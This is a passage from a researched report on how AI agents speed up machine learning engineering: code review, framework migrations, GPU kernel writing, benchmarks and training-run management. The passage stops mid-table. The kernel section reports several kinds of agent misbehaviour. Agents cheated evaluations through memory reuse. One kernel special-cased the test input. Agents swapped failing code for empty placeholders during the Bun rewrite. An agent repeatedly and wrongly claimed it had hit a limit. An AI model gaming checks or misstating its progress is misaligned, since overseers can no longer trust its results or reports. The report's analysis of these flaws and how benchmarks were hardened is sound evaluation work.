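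The speedup probably depends a good deal on the length of the file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotting script takes 40 minutes to write by hand, or three minutes to request and two to check. If the first attempt works, the speedup is 8x and the researcher saves 35 minutes. A configuration file that takes six minutes by hand, with the same five minutes of requesting and checking, gives a speedup of 1.2x and saves one minute. An undetected mistake in that file can waste the whole training run. Agents are more useful for configuration when an experiment needs 30 such files, because one request covers them all.

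### Review as the new constraint

Agents that write more code also create more review work. Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck as the volume of code at the company has grown.

He and colleagues followed this process at a mid-sized software company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Using records for 802 developers, they found that the company reached the goal in the tenth month. The additional pull requests were larger, and more of them were features and bug fixes than routine changes, so the growth didn't consist mainly of boilerplate. The number of pull requests per reviewer also about doubled. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

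The company reversed or repaired merged changes no more often than before. This is fairly reassuring for a software product, where users complain if a feature breaks, but less so for research, where a wrong setting in an experiment may produce a plausible result that no one complains about.

A second study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), combines 24 interviews with a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Reviewers faced more and larger pull requests, and authors who took too little responsibility for the code they submitted. People who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up. The most overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI, so this doesn't prove that AI review is useless, but the study concludes that AI review alone won't solve the problem.

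Leading open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that these projects had more code but fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer still for code from automated accounts. This could partly reflect more boilerplate, which gives reviewers less to discuss, but Bodkin and colleagues worry that people are approving work they don't understand. They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI, and have to stop work on it if they can't.

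The researcher who requested a one-off script is usually its only reviewer, and she can often check it without reading every line. She can compare 20 records from the data loader with the original files, or list the differences between two configuration files that should differ only in the dataset. Comparing the configuration files would not catch the problem in her own experiment. Both files set three passes and differ only in the dataset, but the two models get different amounts of training because the datasets differ in size.

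## Migrating and refactoring large codebases

Migrated code is easier to check than code for a new method, because an older version of the program already works. Migrating software means changing it to do the same job on something new, such as a different framework, a newer version of a library or another kind of chip. The researcher who moved an old paper's code to the current version of a library did a small migration. Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does.

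Machine learning groups also face very large migrations, partly because frameworks go out of date. A framework is a library that supplies the parts of a model and calculates how to adjust its weights during training. Google has thousands of models in TensorFlow, its older framework, and is moving them to JAX, which suits its own AI chips better. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues estimate in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (2026) that doing this by hand would take experts hundreds of years of combined work.

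### How a language model migrates code

Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe a system for one repetitive change. Google stored many ID numbers as 32-bit integers, which run out at about 2.1 billion, and had to widen them to 64 bits. Developers had spent about two years doing this by hand for a single ID. The automated system runs every night:

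1. **Find.** An index of Google's code lists every place that refers to the ID, then every place that refers to those, up to five links away.
2. **Sort.** Simple rules separate the places that need a change from those that don't. Developers look at the unclear ones.
3. **Edit.** A version of Google's Gemini model receives each whole file with the suspect lines marked, and rewrites it. It makes three attempts.
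4. **Check.** The system runs cheap checks first, such as whether the model changed anything except spacing. Then it compiles the code and runs the existing tests.
5. **Hand over.** Developers edit the files that failed, read all the changes and send them to the code's owners for approval.

A plain search for the ID's name would miss some necessary edits. In an example from Ziftci and colleagues, a line shifts an ID by 31 places to read its first bit. A 64-bit ID needs a shift of 63, but the code still compiles with 31.

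### Google's time savings on ordinary code

Three developers used the system for 39 migrations over twelve months, which produced 595 code changes. The model generated 74% of these changes, which is Google's headline figure, but people then edited more than half of the ones it generated. Only 36% of all 595 changes came entirely from the model. It accounted for 69% of the characters edited.

The developers estimated that the system halved the total time, a 2x speedup. If time were proportional to characters edited, the speedup would have been about 3.3x, so people probably still spent a lot of time reading, checking and releasing the changes. Nobody tracked the hours, and the three developers had given feedback on the system while it was being built, which may have biased them in its favour.

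*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa et al., 2025) describes other migrations at the company. One moved 5,359 files from an old Java testing library to its successor in three months, and engineers committed about 87% of the AI-generated code unchanged. The system could make changes faster than engineers could review them, so the team limited how many it generated each week.

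Another migration replaced an old library for dates and times. For small groups of connected files, technical leads estimated from their experience of doing the work by hand that the tool saved about 89% of the time, a speedup of roughly 9x. Larger groups still needed careful ordering and coordination with reviewers, so the saving for the whole migration is probably lower.

### Moving models from TensorFlow to JAX

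Moving a model to JAX means changing how its parts work together. A TensorFlow layer can keep and update its own running averages, for example, while JAX code has to pass them in and out explicitly. Some of Google's models also use custom operations that JAX doesn't have.

Nikolov and colleagues split this work among three kinds of agent. A planner maps the model's dependencies and lists small steps. An orchestrator hands these out one or a few at a time, and a coder writes, compiles and tests the code. The agents also receive "playbooks", written instructions with examples from two YouTube models that people had already migrated.

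The team tested the system on six other YouTube models and compared it with a single agent that had neither the playbooks for this migration nor a planner. An AI judge scored each result against a handmade checklist of what the new model had to contain.

| Models | Single agent: checklist items present | Full system: checklist items present |
|---|---|---|
| Two small | 63% | 89% |
| Two medium | 41% | 83% |
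| Two large | 16% | 62% |

All of the migrated code compiled, even for a large model on which the single agent averaged only 9%. The agent usually got the model's architecture right but often left out loss functions (which measure the error that training reduces) and the weighting of training labels. Compiling is therefore a very weak test of a migrated model. The checklist is a better test, but it mainly measures completeness, and Nikolov and colleagues warn that a perfect score doesn't guarantee correct code.

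Experts needed about 16 hours to migrate the smaller of two production models by hand and 2 hours with the agents, including review and repairs, an 8x speedup. The larger model took about 32 hours by hand and 5 with the agents, a 6.4x speedup. It gained less than the smaller one because the agents' output needed more repair. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7x, because the manual work was already short and people still had to read the AI's code.

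This comparison is better evidence than a general impression of time saved, but it covers only two models. The playbook examples may have come from human-made JAX versions of the same two models, which would have given the agents an advantage they would lack on most models. But the agents also wrote unit tests and the human experts didn't, so the comparison leaves out some of the agents' useful work.

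Google has since advertised the result as "6x faster" migration. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026), in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, write that several months of engineering can shrink to a few weeks. The experts' figures for doing the work by hand were much shorter, at 16 and 32 hours. The months and weeks may include deployment and other work around the model, but the measured speedups don't cover a project that long.

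### Rewriting whole programs

Outside machine learning, agents have migrated a much larger program in one go. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rewriting the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

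Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, around 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. At first none of the code worked, and the agents took their tasks from a list of about 16,000 compiler errors. At one point they started replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, until he changed their instructions.

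Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could run the same tests on the new version, including more than 60,000 on Linux. Sumner merged the rewrite once every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. The rewrite still introduced 19 known bugs, mostly from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a value and added a file to a list. Rust removes that kind of check from the finished program, so the new version never added the file.

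The new version seems to work in practice. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 230 working days each, that is 690 days of work against his 11, a speedup of about 63x. This leaves out the team's later work, including 11 rounds of security review and the repair of the 19 bugs. The agents also used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, so the 63x is uplift on a new task, which can greatly overstate the increase in value. The rewrite did have some value, though, since it fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

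Anthropic gives a similar estimate for a bug-fixing campaign. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API (an interface that lets programs use a service) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The drop in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but we can't calculate a speedup because Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the engineer spent. Anthropic also describes this as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

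MirrorCode, a test that METR developed with Epoch AI, makes the task harder by hiding the original code. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 programs so that its output exactly matches the original's, including on tests the agent never sees. Rein (2026) announced the first results in April. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that a person without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, though such estimates are uncertain.

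The models have probably seen the code of these open-source programs in training, but Epoch AI found that they also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results. Larger programs remain difficult. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and every model failed on the most complex tasks.

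### Comparing two versions of a model

MirrorCode can demand identical output because the original program gives a definite answer for every input. For a machine learning model, the closest test is to copy the old version's weights into the new one, give both the same input and compare the results. *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (2026), which covers moves from the framework PyTorch to JAX, defines two versions as numerically equivalent if

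$$\max \left| f_{\text{old}}(X, W_{\text{old}}) - f_{\text{new}}(X, W_{\text{new}}) \right| < 10^{-7}$$

Here $X$ is the input, and $W_{\text{old}}$ and $W_{\text{new}}$ are the same weights, arranged as each framework requires. The test allows a small difference because computers round numbers, and the order of the calculation affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in machine learning, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Such differences can occur even within a single framework. *RLAX* (2025) reports that JAX combines operations differently when training a model than when only running it, which is enough to change the results.

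A difference therefore doesn't prove that the migration went wrong, and someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The limit of 10⁻⁷ may suit a short function, but it is too strict for many whole models. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared JAX and PyTorch versions of one system and found outputs that differed by up to 0.0023, about 23,000 times that limit. Relative to the size of the outputs, the largest difference was only 0.0016%.

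Setting up the comparison also takes work. Nikolov and colleagues found that transferring weights and internal state between frameworks can be as hard as the migration itself. This is one reason they scored the YouTube models with checklists. They still told the agents to write their own comparisons, because even an unsuccessful one often exposed other mistakes.

Rogers and Ranganathan describe a more thorough check, in which the system repeatedly adjusts the input to maximize the difference between an old layer and its replacement. This search can miss the worst input, so their claim that it verifies equivalence mathematically is too strong. Even if each layer matches its replacement, the new layers can be connected in the wrong order.

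### Same outputs, different training

Two versions of a model that give the same outputs can still learn differently. Copying the weights from one to the other hides any difference in how the two frameworks set starting weights. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of a competition between training methods, found that JAX and PyTorch use different starting weights by default for the same kind of layer. A later analysis of the competition, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), reports that the organisers disabled a fast JAX component because it calculated gradients incorrectly. Gradients determine how training changes each weight, so comparing outputs alone wouldn't reveal such a bug.

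The TensorFlow paper by Nikolov and colleagues contains an example of the problem in its own sample code. To discourage large weights, the original model adds a penalty to the loss equal to 0.0001 times the sum of the squares of one layer's main weights. The JAX version halves that penalty and extends it to every trainable parameter in the model. With the same weights, both versions should give the same outputs, but they would train differently. The code is a short illustration and the effect might be small, but it would be a silent error in a real migration.

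Stricter tests compare more than outputs. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* also compared gradients and weights after one training step. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of long programming tasks for agents, includes a task that ports a robot-control model from JAX to PyTorch. The PyTorch version has to match the JAX version's layers, loss and sampled outputs before the agent gets any credit for making it faster.

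The most direct way to test a migration is to train both the original and migrated versions. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (2025) did this on two standard datasets, and notes that earlier studies found that accuracy differed slightly between TensorFlow and PyTorch under the same settings. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) includes full-scale training in its migration process.

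Training results also vary by chance. Suppose the old version scores between 71.0% and 71.8% in five runs that differ only in their random starting point. A score of 70.9% from the new version could easily be luck, while 69.5% probably means something is wrong. Five runs are practical if each takes an hour, but if each takes three weeks on hundreds of GPUs, the researcher has to rely on shorter runs or a smaller model, where some differences may not show up.

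Google's speedups of 6.4x and 8x leave much of this out. The experts stopped counting hours once they had a trainable model they judged equal in quality to the manual version. Many of the migrated models were not yet in use, so the figures don't include time spent on subtle errors found later. Nikolov and colleagues leave agents that can find and fix unstable training to future work.

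## Writing GPU kernels and speeding up training code

Testing a new kernel is much quicker than testing a migrated model. An agent can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare their outputs and speeds within seconds, so it can keep going through hundreds of failed attempts. It can test a whole training program similarly if the program is small enough to run repeatedly. In both cases, the aim is to do the same calculation in less time. Changing the training recipe so that a model learns more is a different task that takes many small experiments.

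Researchers usually report the result as a speedup of the program, which is separate from the speedup of the work.

### How a kernel gets faster

A GPU moves numbers between its memory and its processing units, and does arithmetic on them. Whichever takes longer sets the minimum running time. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates both times for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, so only more efficient arithmetic can make a good kernel for this job much faster.

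Memory traffic limits the speed of many other operations. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs hardly any arithmetic, but reading and writing a matrix of the same size takes about 0.02 milliseconds. If a model applies ReLU and then doubles every number, two separate kernels each read and write the matrix, which takes about 0.04 milliseconds in total. A fused kernel does both operations on each number before writing it back, so it takes half as long.

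A kernel can also avoid storing intermediate results. In attention, a language model scores how relevant each token is to every other token. For 32,768 tokens, the full table has more than a billion scores and takes up about 2.1 GB in a 16-bit format. A model has many such tables. FlashAttention, a family of kernels written by human experts, processes the scores in small tiles and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. The original version made attention two to four times as fast, according to *AutoKernel* (2026).

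Lower precision speeds up arithmetic, and formats with fewer bits also reduce memory traffic. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode called TF32, which rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the speedup at up to eight times for large matrix multiplications, with a negligible loss of accuracy when running a neural network.

### Write, check, time, repeat

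An agent starts from a slow but correct reference version of the kernel. It writes a candidate kernel, compiles it and fixes any errors. Then it runs the candidate and the reference on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a set tolerance. If they do, it times the candidate over many runs. *AutoKernel* keeps a candidate that passes its five correctness checks and runs faster, and otherwise goes back to the previous version. Many agents also decide what to try next by using a profiler, a tool that measures how long each part of the code takes to run.

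Small choices in this loop affect the result. For example, the first runs on a GPU can include one-time setup work, so a fair test discards them. *The FM Agent* (2025) raised the number of discarded runs from 1 to 32 and timed runs from 10 to 128.

The loop can run for days without a person. *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) describes an agent at Nvidia that worked on one attention kernel for seven days, exploring more than 500 ideas and keeping 40 successive versions. When the agent got stuck or started repeating itself, an automated supervisor reviewed its progress and suggested new directions.

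### KernelBench and METR's kernel study

The best-known test of this skill is *KernelBench* (2025), which has 250 tasks written in PyTorch. There are 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole models. Its main score, fast_p, is the share of all tasks for which the new kernel is correct and runs more than *p* times as fast as the baseline:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \land \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

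Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and each task that meets both conditions adds 1 to the sum. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and writes 80 correct kernels, of which 45 are faster than the baseline and 10 are more than twice as fast. Its fast_1 is 45% and its fast_2 is 10%. A kernel that is 1% faster counts as much towards fast_1 as one that is ten times faster, so fast_1 doesn't measure how large the speedups are.

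*AutoSci* (2026) summarises the poor first results, in which the leading reasoning models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks. On sequences of operations, DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct kernels that ran faster than PyTorch (the fast_1 measure) for 36% of tasks with one attempt and 72% after ten rounds of refinement. Much of the early weakness therefore came from testing the models without refinement.

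METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) made the same point with a larger budget. METR removed 45 flawed tasks from KernelBench, added 14 based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3, and gave most models 300 attempts per task. New attempts built on earlier ones, and faster code was more likely to be chosen as the starting point. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average speedup of 1.81x, and taking the best kernel from any model raised the average to 2.01x. The agents in the original KernelBench study averaged 1.05x by the same measure.

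These speedups are over simple, untuned PyTorch code. METR had no human results to compare them with. It found that its agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2 to new requirements. It also estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years making each model architecture run efficiently, far more effort than its agents put in.

In an earlier METR evaluation that included human experts, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution to one kernel problem that beat those of all nine experts. Most of the agents' attempts across the evaluation achieved almost nothing. But the agents submitted new attempts over ten times faster than the experts did, and a few lucky ones are enough when a test can identify them.

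### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Automated kernel writing works only if the test is sound. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana admitted the flaw, apologised and promised to revise its results.

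The Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, describes how a kernel that does nothing can pass the evaluation with an extremely fast time. A program that requests memory may receive a block that still holds old data. If the evaluation has just calculated the right answer in that block and released it, the kernel can return that answer without computing anything. METR found one such result in its own study and removed it by hand.

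Sakana followed up with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which reports that some cheating kernels could pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50x to 120x. Newer models still find shortcuts. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on ReLU, it wrote a kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned that input unchanged. The test used only positive numbers, which ReLU does not change, so the kernel passed with a speedup of 374x.

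A weak baseline can also exaggerate the speedup from a legitimate kernel. Plain PyTorch usually runs operations one at a time, so almost any kernel that fuses them is faster. It also multiplies matrices at full precision by default. A kernel that uses the lower-precision TF32 format therefore appears much faster, but a researcher could get most of that gain by adding one line to the original program.

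Later work closed many of these gaps:

| Flaw in the test | Later change |
|---|---|
| If every correct output is within 0.01 of zero, a kernel that returns only zeros passes | METR removed tasks with outputs this small |
| Some tasks finish so quickly that starting the kernel takes most of the measured time | Scaling Intelligence Lab made them larger; the ReLU task went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds |
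| A physically impossible speed can count as a record | Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing results with the limits of the hardware |
| All the input numbers are small and positive | Zhang and colleagues also test negative, larger and much smaller numbers |
| The kernel may use TF32 while the baseline does not | Zhang and colleagues turn on TF32 for the baseline |
| A tolerance of 0.01 can hide a loss of precision | *The FM Agent* uses 0.0001 |
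| The tasks cover running a model but not training it | *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* adds the backward pass, which calculates gradients |

Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5's correct kernels ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. With the TF32 baseline and the additional inputs, Zhang and colleagues found that they ran only 0.88 times as fast. None of the seven models tested was faster than PyTorch on average under these conditions. The fairer baseline accounted for nearly all of GPT-5.5's drop on sequences of operations. On single operations, the new inputs also mattered because they exposed shortcuts like the one for ReLU.

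The 0.88x understates what a researcher would gain, because she would keep the old kernel whenever the new one was slower. GPT-5.5 beat the stronger baseline on 52% of single operations, 65% of sequences and 32% of whole models. The models also got five independent attempts at each task but could not test a kernel and improve it. *AutoKernel* reports that CUDA Agent, which learned by practising on kernels with feedback, beat PyTorch's automatic optimiser on all of KernelBench's single operations and sequences and on 92% of its whole models. With fast_1 that close to its maximum, KernelBench is no longer very informative about the best agents.

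### Competing with expert kernels

It is harder to beat kernels that specialists have spent months tuning. Chen and colleagues at Nvidia tested their agent against such kernels for attention on Blackwell, a recent generation of the company's GPUs. In seven days, the agent produced a kernel up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. For shorter texts without causal masking (which stops tokens from using later ones), the difference was within measurement noise. The agent then adapted its kernel to another type of attention in about 30 minutes, with similar gains.

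The agent could consult FlashAttention-4's source code, so it was improving on the experts' design rather than inventing one. Even so, this is a big change from early 2025, when METR's agents could not adapt an older version of the same kernel.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from KernelSeek, an agent that worked with occasional questions from a person. Its two attention kernels ran on average 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on Hopper GPUs and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell, the next generation. Against the fastest existing kernel in each test, the averages fell to 1.10 and 1.07 times, and the Blackwell kernel matched or beat that baseline in only 63 of 124 tests. A researcher who already uses the best available kernel for each job would therefore gain a few per cent from switching, and only in some cases.

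A faster kernel also has to work inside a real model. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that compares agents' kernels with the ones that production software already uses. The benchmark first tests each kernel alone, then puts an agent's winning kernels into 11 complete models. The table covers four of the five agents. The end-to-end speedups count only models that gave correct results after the benchmark removed broken kernels.

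| Agent | Speedup on model layers, tested alone | Models that worked with all winning kernels | Models that worked after removals | End-to-end speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48x | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15x |
| Claude Code | 4.74x | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09x |
| KDA | 3.05x | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13x |
| Codex | 2.92x | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96x |

Letting the agents write the larger kernels on top of their own smaller ones raised the best end-to-end speedup to 1.25x. For software that serves language models, the results stayed within 6% of the existing kernels.

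Most of the identified failures involved fitting a kernel into the surrounding software. Some kernels conflicted with PyTorch's compiler, and others crashed on input sizes the isolated test had never used. One set passed every kernel check, but the image model using it produced only textures. Problems like these might partly explain why OpenAI's agents, working alone, finish only 25% of their tasks on inference and serving code, even though a single kernel is easy to test.

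KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds a procedure for planning and review. Its kernels looked no better than Claude Code's when each ran alone, but they worked in all 11 models. KDA would probably save more time for an engineer who had to repair the kernels by hand, although FastKernels doesn't measure human time.

### From a kernel to a training run

Training a model involves many kernels, so a gain in one of them shrinks when spread over the whole run. If a kernel takes a share $s$ of each training step and becomes $g$ times as fast, the step gets shorter by

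$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

Making a kernel 1.3 times as fast when it takes 10% of the training step shortens the step by 0.10 × (1 − 1/1.3), or about 2.3%. Even an infinitely fast kernel could shorten the step by only 10%. The formula assumes that nothing else happens while the kernel runs. If the GPU is also waiting for data from other GPUs, a faster kernel may save no time.

Google has published one of the few examples that give both a kernel's speedup and the resulting cut in training time. In its AlphaEvolve system, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automated evaluator scores them, and the best versions become the starting points for new ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If 23%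 faster means 1.23 times as fast, the formula implies that this kernel took up about 5% of the training time.

Cutting training time by one per cent can still be worth a lot. On a 100-day run with 10,000 GPUs, it saves 10,000 GPU-days, and the next run can use the same kernel. The value of the saving depends on how much computing the company does, and has little to do with how long the kernel took to write.

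Gains can be much larger when the whole program has room for improvement. Google Cloud advertises that Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models. Google Cloud sells AlphaEvolve, so this claim is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but a doubling is plausible for code that specialists have not spent years tuning.

### Anthropic's training-code test

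Anthropic has repeated one such test with each new model since at least May 2025. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

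If the original program took 52 minutes, it would take about 17 minutes after Opus 4's changes, about 13 minutes after the researcher's and about one minute after Mythos Preview's. This is strong evidence that Claude has become better at the task, since the starting code and the checks stayed the same.

The size of the speedup is much less informative. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. Suppose one version of a program takes 520 seconds because it loads every example separately, and a tidier version takes 40. If an agent gets both down to 10 seconds, the speedup is 52x for the first and 4x for the second. Code for training a large commercial model is more like the tidier version, because engineers have already removed the obvious waste. The 1% saving on Gemini is a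 more realistic guide to how much one improvement can speed up such code.

The test doesn't show how much faster Claude makes the work of speeding up code by 52x, because nobody knows how long a person would need to get that far, or whether they could. Claude and a person can be compared only at 4x. If a researcher spent ten minutes instructing Claude and checking a version of the code that ran four times as fast, the work would be done 24 to 48 times as fast. The ten minutes is an invented figure, and would be far too low for training code that a company's next model depended on.

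### How much human time agents save

Google comes closest to reporting the time saved on kernels. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduces the job "from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments". The weeks are human time and the days are mostly machine time, so dividing one by the other would not show how much the work sped up. People also have to prepare the search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions based on expert knowledge, a first version of the code and the evaluator that scores each new version.

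Suppose an expert would need 15 working days to tune a kernel by hand (the numbers here are invented). With AlphaEvolve, she spends two days writing the evaluator and one day checking and installing the best kernel it finds. She finishes 5x faster, whether the kernel itself ends up 5% or 50% faster. If she can reuse the evaluator for a similar kernel, the second job may take only a day, a 15x speedup. But if the evaluator has a loophole, she could lose more time than she saved.

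KernelSeek gives more detail on what a person does during the search. Over 16 sessions for its two attention kernels, the agent made 11,532 tool calls (such as running a command or editing a file) and received 162 human messages, typically a sentence or two long. If each message took 15 minutes, including time to read the agent's work, the human time would total about 40 hours. Teams of experts spent months on each competing kernel, but they also had to work out the design, much of which was public by the time work on KernelSeek started.

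The person wrote none of the code and mostly kept the agent from giving up or working on the wrong thing. The agent claimed more than a hundred times that something was impossible or had reached a limit. After it called its speed on some tests a genuine ceiling, a question from the person led it to profile the steps around the kernel, and it found that the program was needlessly filling a block of memory on every call. Removing this step raised the average speedup over FlashAttention-3 from 1.02x to 1.13x. A person needs some experience with such systems to know when to doubt an agent's claim that it has reached a limit.

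Oliaro and colleagues also built an agent that worked without human questions. It had more reference material and an automated system for choosing what to try, but its kernel stopped getting faster at about half the speed of FlashAttention-3. KernelSeek reached 1.13x FlashAttention-3's speed on the same 26 tests in the same week. The comparison used one run of each agent, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related kernel. Nvidia's agent beat FlashAttention-4 without any human messages, so a person is not always necessary. For now, someone who knows which measurement to ask for can probably save an agent days of searching.

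Many kernels would never have been worth an expert's time. METR calculated that having o3-mini optimise a PyTorch model paid for itself once the model ran for more than 27 hours on an H100. Human kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, which makes sense only for much larger jobs. On a project with a few hundred dollars of computing, the researcher would otherwise have run the slow version, so an agent can make the experiments finish sooner but doesn't replace any human work.

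## Launching, watching and repairing training runs

Once the code is fast enough, someone has to start the experiments and keep them running. Some of this work, such as resubmitting a job after a GPU breaks, takes little skill, but working out why a model has suddenly stopped learning can take an expert days.

### The work by hand

Suppose a researcher wants to compare five learning rates, with four runs for each. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. She writes 20 configurations and submits them to a scheduler, the program that assigns a shared cluster's machines to waiting jobs. Then she waits for free GPUs.

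While the runs are going, she checks their graphs. The instructions for *nanochat*, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training language models, suggest following the model's error on unseen text, its score on a set of tests, and hardware figures such as memory use and tokens processed per second. If a run crashes because the GPU runs out of memory, she reduces the number of examples it processes at once from 32 to 16, then to 8, until the run fits.

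*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives three reasons to restart a job: an error, a stuck process, or abnormal behavior in a measurement such as the loss. The job then goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and loses any progress since. At the time, developers usually restarted jobs by hand.

Large training runs fail often. Meta trained its language model OPT-175B on 992 GPUs, and *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the team paused training and ran tests to find the faulty machines. It replaced more than 100 machines, which suggests that at least 70 more restarts were automatic. When the loss diverged, meaning it grew instead of shrinking, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

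*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of them. The run still spent over 90% of its time on useful training, partly because Meta had built tools to diagnose and fix problems quickly.

### Restarts without an agent

Ordinary software can handle many restarts. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes having to resubmit the job by hand after every error, but notes that a standard scheduler feature can queue the next job in advance. *Leto* (2026) cites reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study with 256 GPUs. Other failures require replacing the faulty machine before restarting. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spare machines for this purpose and having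 hardware trouble almost every week.

Large clusters can now recover from most failures without human help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 99 failures in one large training deployment, 89 of which resolved automatically. In two cases, automatic recovery failed and people had to restore service. An agent that only resubmits crashed jobs would therefore save little time on such a cluster, though it could save a lot for a small group that has no recovery scripts.

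Agents could save more time on failures that need investigation. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes 37 interruptions from numerical problems during a run on 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and finding the causes took between several hours and several days.

### Handing a sweep to an agent

A researcher could delegate her 20 runs like this:

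1. **Instruct.** She tells the agent what the sweep should compare, which settings must stay fixed and how many GPU-hours it may use.
2. **Launch.** The agent writes the configurations, tries one for a few minutes and then submits all 20.
3. **Watch.** It reads the error logs, loss values, memory use and speed, and checks when each run last completed a step.
4. **Repair.** It fixes problems within the limits she has set and records every change.
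5. **Report.** It tabulates the results and lists any runs that failed or behaved oddly.

In the third step, the agent should read the original measurements. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) warns that many web-based monitoring tools show only a sample of them, which can hide a spike in the loss. The agent also needs to check that runs are still making progress, because some failures produce no error message. In the deployment described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a software bug made jobs hang instead of crash when network cards were faulty.

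The limits for the fourth step might look like this (the rules are invented):

| Problem | The agent may | It must call the researcher |
|---|---|---|
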